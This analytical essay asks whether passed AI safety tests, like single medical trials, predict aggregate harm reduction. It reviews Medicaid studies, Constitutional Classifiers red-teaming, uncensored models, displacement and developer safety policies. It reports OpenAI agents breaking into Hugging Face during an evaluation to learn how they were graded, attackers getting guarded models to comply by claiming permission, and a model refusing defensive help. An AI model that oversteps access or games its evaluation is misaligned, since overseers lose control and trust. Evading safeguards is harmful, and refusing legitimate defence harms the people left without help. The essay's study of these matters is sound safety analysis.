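The largest studies are not randomised. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, allowed states to open Medicaid to nearly all adults with low incomes. Most states that expanded Medicaid did so in 2014, and some never did. Researchers can therefore check whether deaths fell more in the states that expanded than in the others, assuming that deaths would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups.

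Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2021) linked a large census survey to records of deaths and Medicaid enrolment for low-income people aged 55 to 64, as described in Georgetown CCF's *NBER Studies Look at Medicaid Expansion and Mortality* (2021). Enrolment rose by 12.8 percentage points and deaths fell, but the range of possible effects was wide.

*Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer, 2023) covers more than 37 million adults aged 19 to 59, practically everyone in the country who was poor enough to qualify and not disabled. Medicaid enrolment rose by 12 percentage points, and deaths across the whole group fell by 2.5%. If the entire benefit went to the new enrollees, their risk of dying fell by 2.5/12, or about 21%. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) summarises a version of the paper with the same estimates, which puts the number of lives saved at 27,400.

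Even with 37 million people, the interval around the 2.5% estimate runs from 0.4% to 4.5%, and the interval around the 21% estimate runs from about 4% to 38%. The power formula overstates the power here because it treats people as independent, but a recession or an overdose epidemic can change a whole state's death rate. Adding more people from the same fifty states can't remove that uncertainty.

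Several checks support the result. Wyse and Meyer published their analysis plan before they began, which left little room to choose a method that favored a particular result. Deaths in the two sets of states had moved in parallel before the expansions. Deaths did not fall significantly among people with higher incomes, who gained little coverage. Using those people as a further comparison lowered the estimate for new enrollees from 21% to 17.7%.

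Caution is still warranted, because non-randomised studies have misled people about Medicaid before. *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime*, by Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, used the Oregon lottery and found no significant effect on crime. Its confidence intervals excluded most of the estimates from non-randomised studies. However, Miller also led the 2021 mortality study, and her work on both papers supports Goldin's remark to Hanson that these researchers publish null results as well as positive ones.

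Evidence on medicines points the same way as Wyse and Meyer. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, which Alexander highlights, studied 65-year-olds whose birth month happened to determine how much Medicare would spend on their drugs before they had to pay more themselves. Deaths rose by 13.9% for every $100 cut from the monthly budget. The patients at highest risk cut back most on the drugs that would have helped them most, such as statins for heart disease. Penn LDI's *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality Following Medicaid Disenrollment* estimates that 13.2 more people per thousand died each year after losing a drug subsidy, close to the 12 that the earlier study would predict. But stopping a drug suddenly can be more dangerous than never starting it, so these deaths may overstate how much the same drugs help new patients.

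### What is settled, and what people still dispute

By May 2024 Hanson and Alexander agreed about more than their first posts suggested. Hanson accepted that his comparisons of medicine with casinos and bloodletting may have misled readers, and that the experiments found no clear effects partly because they were too small. He said people can tell good treatments from bad, but not well enough to identify which half of medicine to cut. Alexander apologised for misrepresenting him and called the clarified position "pretty reasonable". He agreed that doctors do many useless things, such as ordering needless tests and giving antibiotics for viral illnesses. He thought his case would stand without the taxpayer letters, and said he would not be surprised if expensive insurance saved few more lives than cheap insurance.

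Nearly everyone who knows this evidence accepts that many treatments work for the patients who need them and that some care is wasted. American experiments have consistently found that better insurance leads people to use more care, and the Oregon experiment showed that it protects them from ruinous bills. The null results from Oregon and Karnataka are compatible with the clinical trials, because neither experiment could have detected the effects we would expect from those trials.

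RAND's results are harder to explain away, because people with free care did get more of it and the health estimates were precise. Alexander admits he found it "moderately surprising" that scores on none of the health questionnaires improved. RAND's families may have had little to gain from free care, whereas Medicaid reached poor people who often had no insurance. That would reconcile RAND with Wyse and Meyer, but nobody has shown that it is the whole explanation.

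The size of the benefit and its value for money remain uncertain. Wyse and Meyer estimate that the expansions cost $5.4 million per life saved, about half the $10 to 11 million at which the federal government values a life. If the true fall in deaths were at the low end of their interval, each life saved would have cost around $30 million.

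## How far does the medical comparison apply to AI safety?

The medical evidence suggests an argument for doubting that AI safety techniques do much good overall.

1. AI safety techniques pass their own tests.
2. Those tests leave out how people react to a technique, how it combines with other techniques, and how much harm finally occurs.
3. When researchers measured the total effect of more medical care, the gain was much smaller than trials of single treatments had led people to expect.
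4. So a passed test is only weak evidence that a technique lowers aggregate risk.

The conclusion is about how strong the evidence is. Even if every step holds, the argument does not show that the techniques fail, just as the RAND experiment did not show that blood pressure drugs fail.

### Two techniques that passed

Two results from 2026 are about as close as AI safety comes to a successful clinical trial.

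In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety measures). The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

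For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and reading each other's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers scored it on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that it achieved on each:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

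They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions of the gap closed on the n benchmarks and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

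The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the top method for each also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, for almost every failure, to an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' winner was the best of about 150. The improvements were also partial. On sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

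The other result concerns Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that screens conversations with Anthropic's deployed Claude models and blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a set of written rules, the "constitution". According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

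Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A detector that needs little computing power monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that examines both the question and the answer. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack worked on all eight. During a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation required.

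Both techniques passed their tests, but the classifier figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found three or four in the 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the two systems were equally hard to break, chance would produce a result as good as the new system's about one time in seven. A separate test on some 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers also favoured the new design, which makes a real improvement more likely. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares the new system with the 0.38% rate published for the original. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073% of real queries, and compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third.

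Whether a system passes also depends on who attacks it. In an intermediate version of the system, attackers in Anthropic's reward programme found no jailbreak that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What the tests leave out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for using a test to predict how a system will behave once deployed. The test needs enough cases to detect a difference that matters, the cases must resemble real use, and good performance must extend to cases outside the test. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark addresses the third condition, and Anthropic's month of real traffic addresses the second, at least for refusals.

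Safety tests can capture some of the ways people react. Anthropic's attackers could change tactics whenever an attempt failed, and they had an incentive to do so. But they had to attack this one system, while a real attacker can switch to another company's model. Ordinary users also had little chance to react, because the month of real traffic was a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system's verdicts are recorded without affecting anyone's conversation.

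Some tests do measure combined effects. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can worsen another, so in a further study they had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any change that made one of the ten significantly worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

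That procedure protects only against side effects that somebody thought to measure. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of a prompt meant to make medical AI less overconfident. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one AI judge and by 13.1 when scored by a judge from a different family of models. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model, which the overconfidence score alone would not have shown.

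Neither of the two successful studies measured harm to people. Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as "only proxies" for bad behaviour in deployment, and Cunningham and colleagues counted forbidden answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such tests with trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure what happens to them. Such outcomes are relatively easy to define in mental health, but researchers have checked them less often in studies of newer chatbots. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that half the studies of older, rule-based chatbots tested whether patients benefited clinically, compared with 16% of studies of chatbots built on language models.

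Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public benchmarks already measured. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the results come from the part of AI safety where success is easiest to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI-produced safety research on less well-defined problems could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

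### Does medicine support the argument?

The statement about medicine needs the most correction, because RAND measured the marginal effect of medicine, not its total effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman drew this distinction in *Total vs. marginal effects* (2007) when someone cited the study to argue that health care does little overall. The later Medicaid studies did find fewer deaths.

RAND supports a narrower claim, about adding care for people who already have a fair amount. Whether this carries over to AI depends on how much protection a system already has. Adding a second filter to a chatbot that already refuses nearly all dangerous requests resembles the additional care in RAND. Anthropic's first classifiers were more like a first course of vaccinations, because 86% of jailbreaks worked on the model without them.

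The comparison also depends on who counts as the patient. *Model Medicine* (2026), which proposes a clinical framework for AI, names the model as the patient. Researchers can then treat one copy of a model and leave an identical copy untreated, which is a better-controlled trial than any doctor could run. But the people a model could harm are mostly its users and strangers, so an assessment of overall risk has to count the public as the patient.

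| | If the model is the patient | If the public is the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change in training, or a filter | The same technique in ordinary use |
| Dose | Amount of safety training, or strictness of the filter | Share of all AI use that the technique covers |
| Patient | One version of one model | Everyone whom AI systems could harm |
| Outcome | Benchmark score, or share of attacks that succeed | Deaths, injuries and financial losses |

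In the trials by Chen and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, the model was the patient, whereas the RAND experiment came closer to treating the public. The two successful AI results therefore resemble drug trials that measure only a laboratory reading, except that the reading comes from the model and the harm would fall on someone else. Vaccination is probably the closest medical parallel, since it also protects people other than those who receive it.

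### Where AI differs from medicine

A passed test is less informative in AI than in medicine for several reasons. One is that attackers study new safeguards and look for ways around them, whereas high blood pressure does not change in response to a published drug trial. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but through natural selection rather than deliberate effort. After Anthropic introduced its first classifiers, further testing revealed two broad kinds of attack that could evade them.

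AI systems affect one another too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI agent declines to fetch sensitive data while another, given an innocent-looking task, provides a way to get it. Each response would pass a test on its own. Some evidence suggests that a model's safety depends on whether it works with other models. In a recommendation task in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's safety score differed by 0.166 between working alone and working in a team. Across all the models, the average team score was 0.75. Developers also influence each other, and *Collective Action Problems*, part of an AI safety textbook, warns that competition between them can lead to results that none of them wants, even if each system is reliable.

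Rare disasters may also account for most of the overall risk. Suppose everyday AI accidents kill 1,000 people a year, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million. The catastrophe adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, for a total of 11,000. A technique that halves the everyday accidents lowers the total by less than 5%. One that cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth saves twice as many expected lives, but the difference wouldn't show in the death figures for an ordinary year. Anthropic's classifiers target this sort of rare event, so a lack of visible benefit would be weak evidence against them. By contrast, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't be applied to dangerous failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

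AI safety test results also go out of date quickly. Doctors can still learn from a 1985 blood pressure trial because human bodies have hardly changed. But Anthropic's detector reads the internal activity of a particular model, and a new model has different internals. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that even a good randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports conclusions only about the combination of model, clinicians and working routine that the researchers tested. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring after release, which regulators already do for medical devices. In the United States, a database of device failures revealed that some were linked to race, which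 led to new guidelines on who should take part in earlier testing.

The speed and reach of AI companies can also help safety. Low enrolment diluted the health effects of Oregon's lottery, but Anthropic's detector can screen every exchange with a model without users having to enrol or keep up a treatment. Because a handful of companies serve most people who use chatbots, a technique that all of them adopted could reach nearly everyone within weeks. For a fault that harms ordinary users, such as sycophantic advice, gains in tests could therefore carry over to ordinary use better than many medical gains do. Reach helps much less against a determined attacker, who needs only one capable system that lacks the safeguard.

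### How much risk is decided outside the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in criticising tests on models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that harm depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, and that the model often lacks information about that setting. Their main example is phishing, where a fraudulent email leads someone to a malicious website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with only the linked page being malicious, so a model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refuses to write any emails. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about biology, and would still have to obtain materials and grow the organism.

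They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. Engineers practise it when they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself, whatever its use, including whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

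Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in work on models. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. In their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) has reduced harmful and biased answers and can hinder casual attackers.

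O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Open-weight models add to the case for protection within the model, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the developer's external filters. (As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, retraining might undo the internal protection too.)

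Much of this disagreement depends on h, the share of a given kind of harm that relies on requests a safeguard could recognise as dangerous. If the safeguard blocks 95% of those requests, and the people it blocks do not find another route, it prevents 0.95 × h of the harm. That is 19% if h is 20%, which might be too high for phishing, and about 86% if h is 90%. Because the test does not measure h, the same result can mean a small or a large reduction in harm.

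Events in 2026 complicated Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still hold that alignment alone is not enough, and expect additional money to do more good if companies spend it on controlling what agents can do. The incident also shows that safeguards on customer use can miss part of the overall risk, since the agents did this damage during OpenAI's own tests.

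### How weak is the evidence?

A passed test is strong evidence only if techniques that do not lower aggregate risk usually fail it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all proposed techniques would lower aggregate risk and that 95% of those pass their tests. If 10% of the others also pass, the probability that a technique which passes lowers risk is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 90%.

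If 60% of the others pass, the same calculation gives a 61% probability that a technique that passes lowers risk, only slightly above the 50% we started with. A failure would be far more informative. Only 5% of the useful techniques fail, compared with 40% of the others, so the probability that a failed technique lowers risk is about 11%. Tests like these can therefore be good at ruling out bad techniques even when a pass is weak evidence that a technique works.

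Nobody knows what share of the AI safety techniques that pass their own tests fail to lower overall risk. Medicine can't supply the number, because RAND measured the effect of a large bundle of care rather than the share of successful treatments that turn out to be useless. The share must vary with the harm. It is probably low for techniques that stop a chatbot from inventing facts, if the test questions resemble the ones people ask, because the false answer is much of the harm. It is probably higher for filters against phishing or hacking, because an attacker can rephrase the request, split it into harmless pieces or use another model.

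## Does harm move elsewhere when one AI system is made safer?

When a safeguard stops someone from getting an AI system's help with a crime, that person may give up or try another system. Substitution occurs when users, attackers or business move from a system that has become safer to one that is less safe. A test of the safer system can't detect this, because any resulting harm happens elsewhere.

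### How much harm is left

The net effect of a safeguard depends on four quantities:

- **a**, the share of all harmful attempts that people make on the guarded system
- **b**, the share of those attempts that the safeguard blocks
- **m**, the share of blocked people who move to another system
- **r**, their success there, relative to the success they would have had on the first system without the safeguard

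The safeguard blocks a × b of all attempts. A fraction m × r of the blocked attempts leads to harm anyway, on another system. What remains is the true reduction:

fall in total harm = a × b × (1 − m × r)

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, each of which would do the same harm without safeguards. They use one AI system for 600 of them, and its developer then adds a safeguard that blocks 95% of the attempts made with it. The table compares two invented cases.

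| | Half move and are 80% as successful | 90% move and are 95% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | 570 | 570 |
| People who move | 285 | 513 |
| Harms they do elsewhere | 228 | 487 |
| Harms from attempts the safeguard misses | 30 | 30 |
| Harms from the 400 attempts on other systems | 400 | 400 |
| Total harms | 658 | 917 |
| Fall from 1,000 | 34% | 8% |

The safeguard scores 95% on its own test in both cases. In the second case, raising that score to 99% would reduce total harm by only another third of a percentage point. Halving how often the movers succeed elsewhere would increase the reduction from 8% to 33%, even if it didn't affect the 400 attempts that people were already making there.

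A safeguard can also increase total harm. If 90% of blocked people move to another system and are 20% more successful there, total harm rises by about 5%. This could happen if the first company had been finding and closing suspicious accounts, and the people it blocked switched to a model on their own computers, where nobody monitors them.

The value of r depends on the task. Almost any language model can write a convincing phishing email, so r is probably close to 1 for phishing. It should be lower for finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, as long as the most capable models have good safeguards and the others are clearly worse at it.

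### What people can move to

Users blocked by one AI system have plenty of alternatives. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest that someone has weakened their safety training. By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories (each usually holding one model) from 1,303 accounts, and they had been downloaded at least 43.1 million times. The number of new models grew fastest in the second half of 2024. Growth has since slowed, possibly because companies released fewer notable models to modify.

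The repository count probably includes models made for interactive fiction, because one of the search terms was "roleplay". Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one person may download the same model repeatedly and a single copy on a company's server may serve thousands of people. The repositories were less than half a percent of everything on Hugging Face, and their combined downloads were only slightly higher than those of one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

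The study also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. But a model that complies may not be capable enough to help much. The most common size in the collection was about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size can run on a good home computer but is far smaller than the leading models. For a difficult crime, r could therefore be low even if the model never refuses.

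Larger open-weight models are a more serious alternative. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a 2026 evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On hacking and biology tasks, SaferAI found that it trailed two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by just a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in the evaluation, whereas Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. (The comparison of their hacking ability must therefore be incomplete.)

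If the gap really is a few months, a safeguard on a leading closed model works partly as a delay. Someone Claude refuses to help can wait for an open model of similar ability. A delay is still useful in computer security if defenders use it to repair their software. It is probably less useful in biology, where vulnerabilities take longer than a few months to fix.

Some closed models are also easier to misuse than others. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least fix a weakness for all their users once they know about it. Z.ai can fix GLM-5.2 on its own website, but not in the copies people have already downloaded.

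Refusals also push honest users towards these models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after a leading commercial model refused to help. The formula leaves out this effect on honest users because it includes only harmful attempts.

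### Which models do malicious users choose?

Many criminals still use AI models that refuse their requests, which suggests that switching to another model takes effort. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes hackers who misuse Google's Gemini and concludes that they "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones instead. Google's investigators also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as a custom AI running on its own machines, actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

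Some attackers keep using an AI system after it refuses a request. A hacking group based in China, which Google calls UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix the group's code and do research. Gemini refused to help the group create prohibited tools, but the group kept using it for other work until Google eventually disabled the group's accounts.

The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that criminals and government-backed hackers were still using commercial models and going to considerable trouble to get anonymous access to the premium versions. People rarely do that when a free alternative is just as good, so r is presumably below 1 for at least some of their work.

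OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which a refusal failed to stop an operation. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also described teams running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

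The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. The videos that OpenAI's investigators found on YouTube had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. In another operation described in the same report, a user linked to a Russian network had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, a difference OpenAI attributes mainly to how many followers each account had. If followers matter that much, the campaign against Takaichi would probably have reached few people even if ChatGPT had not refused to help.

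Chinese operators don't always choose Chinese models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American technology policy. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so they had to disguise their location. OpenAI could not tell why they preferred ChatGPT to a local model. They may have chosen it for its better English or out of habit.

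There are signs that misuse is moving between AI systems more often. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the malicious users the company banned increasingly seemed to use several models. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* for the first half of 2026 finds that more individual criminals are running open-source AI tools on their own computers. ReliaQuest, a security company, found underground sellers offering discounted accounts for leading commercial models alongside lists of uncensored models. Rapid7, another security company, reports that most criminal AI services are built on commercial or open-weight models. Flashpoint, ReliaQuest and Rapid7 sell protection against such threats, which gives them a reason to emphasise growth.

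For the security group Cisco Talos, Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs of attackers' conversations with AI tools. In one case, an attacker abandoned a guarded model for an uncensored one, which did the task. But most attackers did not need to switch, because the guarded models usually complied once the attacker claimed to have permission. For these users the safeguards blocked much less than 95%, so b was low.

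That makes it risky to treat m as a constant. Attackers may stay on commercial models partly because the safeguards rarely hinder them. SecurityBrief UK, summarising ReliaQuest's research, reports repeated complaints on criminal forums about the restrictions on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. If companies tightened those restrictions, more of the complainers might leave. The small number of people who leave because of a weak safeguard is therefore a poor guide to how many would leave because of a strong one.

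Google and OpenAI also see mainly the malicious users who stayed on their services. If 700 out of 1,000 malicious users switched to models on their own computers, a company that investigates its own accounts would find some of the remaining 300 and could truthfully report that malicious users rely on commercial models. Cisco's logs have a similar bias because they come from tools that connect to cloud-based AI.

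So some malicious users stay and some leave, and these reports give good reason to doubt that everyone moves and does equally well elsewhere. But none of them estimates m or r, so we can't tell whether a typical safeguard is closer to the 34% case or the 8% case. To find out, researchers would need to follow people after a refusal, or count the harm from every system they might use.

### Does crime move when police target one place?

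Criminologists have studied a similar problem for decades. If police add many patrols to one street, burglars might move to the next one, which criminologists call displacement. But crime on nearby streets sometimes falls too, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols end, an effect known as diffusion of benefits.

In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder in particular settings, for example with better locks or cameras. Across 574 observations, they found displacement (crime shifting rather than stopping) in 26% and diffusion of benefits (crime also falling beyond the project's target) in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare them, the amount of crime that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

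In 2011, Bowers and colleagues found 44 studies of police work focused on small areas and could combine the results of 16. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas and didn't change significantly in the surrounding areas, though the estimates there leaned towards a fall.

A later experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. Christopher Blattman and colleagues reported in 2021 on 1,919 streets that the city had randomly assigned to receive extra patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets. The results ruled out a fall in total crime of more than about 2 to 3%. Murders and rapes may have fallen by about 5% across the city, but the evidence for this was weak.

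The difference between types of crime makes sense, because a thief who wants money can steal a phone somewhere else, whereas a drunken fight outside a bar probably won't restart across town after police break it up. AI misuse may follow a similar pattern. A fraud gang depends on fraud for income and will look for another model, but someone who asks a chatbot for help hurting an ex-partner in a moment of anger may not.

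In other respects, displacement is likely to be greater with AI than with policing. A burglar has to travel and learn a new neighbourhood, whereas a chatbot user can open a rival's website in seconds. Running a large open-weight model privately is harder, since it takes expensive hardware and some skill. Studies of policing also look mostly at nearby streets and can miss crime that moves further away or changes form. The crime research is a good reason not to assume that all harm moves, but it can't be used to set m for AI.

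### When developers respond to each other

Customers can switch to other AI systems, just as attackers can. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't delay, and more of the world's AI use then happens on the rival's system. Two leading companies have written this concern into their safety policies.

In February, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. This version changed the company's earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic explains the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that what matters for society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers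 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, it promises to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Some stricter promises depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of Anthropic's research staff, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

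The policy also covers decisions to go ahead based on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

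OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

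The formula helps explain why these clauses are both appealing and dangerous. Suppose five developers each receive a fifth of all harmful attempts, and a safeguard blocks 95% of the attempts on any system that has it. As in the second case above, 90% of blocked people switch to another system, and they are 95% as successful on one without the safeguard.

| Developers with the safeguard | Fall in total harm |
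|---|---|
| One of five | 3% |
| Four of five | 11% |
| All five | 91% |

The last figure is so much higher because people who move to another system run into the same safeguard there. This assumes they try only one more system. If they kept trying, more would get through. A developer that adopts the safeguard alone achieves little, which supports Anthropic's point about the ecosystem, but the last of the five developers to adopt it achieves more than the other four combined.

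Suppose all five companies have the safeguard and one drops it. Each of the other four could calculate that dropping its own would increase harm by less than 3% of the original total, and might decide that this is too little to matter. If all four did so, the remaining 11% reduction would disappear, and the industry would be far short of the 91% reduction even if the first company later restored its safeguard. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would limit this effect, but it doesn't specify how much more protective OpenAI would be.

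In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its first in 2023, and many modelled theirs on it. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. For future models, it now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

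The exception for competitors is older than version 3.0 and has grown. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund warn that such a clause gives companies a reason to argue that they add little to the total risk, even when they add a lot.

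They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protection, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, though these still depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

Anthropic argues in its defence that good practices also spread. It credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and notes that some companies have since built classifiers against biological weapons. This would be a diffusion of benefits across the industry, but it is Anthropic's own assessment, and the other companies may have had their own reasons for acting. If rivals do follow Anthropic's example, the critics' fear becomes more plausible, because they could also follow it in lowering standards.

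Open-weight models limit what even a complete agreement among closed developers could achieve. Once people can download a capable model without safeguards, it permanently has the same effect as the fifth developer. The agreement then can't achieve the 91% reduction for any harm that the open model can help with. It would mainly prevent misuse of abilities that only closed models have, and only until open models gain them too.

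## Do safety gains lead developers and users to take more risk?

When something makes people or firms safer, those same people or firms may respond by taking more risk. This is called risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely, and a company with a better filter may release a more powerful model.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, dual brakes, a padded instrument panel, a tougher windshield and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman objected in 1975 that these studies assumed people would drive the safer cars the same way they drove the old ones. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* quotes his argument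 that drivers trade safety for "driving intensity", meaning speed and thrills. Under this argument, a safer car lets them have more of both for the same risk.

In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman describes how he tested whether car safety rules reduced deaths. His research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate, but found no benefit. Fewer people died inside cars than expected, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset the gain almost completely.

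Peltzman's conclusion depends heavily on his estimate of what would have happened nationwide without the rules. His comparisons between places did not show the same shift from occupant to pedestrian deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations for the trend over time and found them unstable. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some offsetting, but the protection from the devices was much larger.

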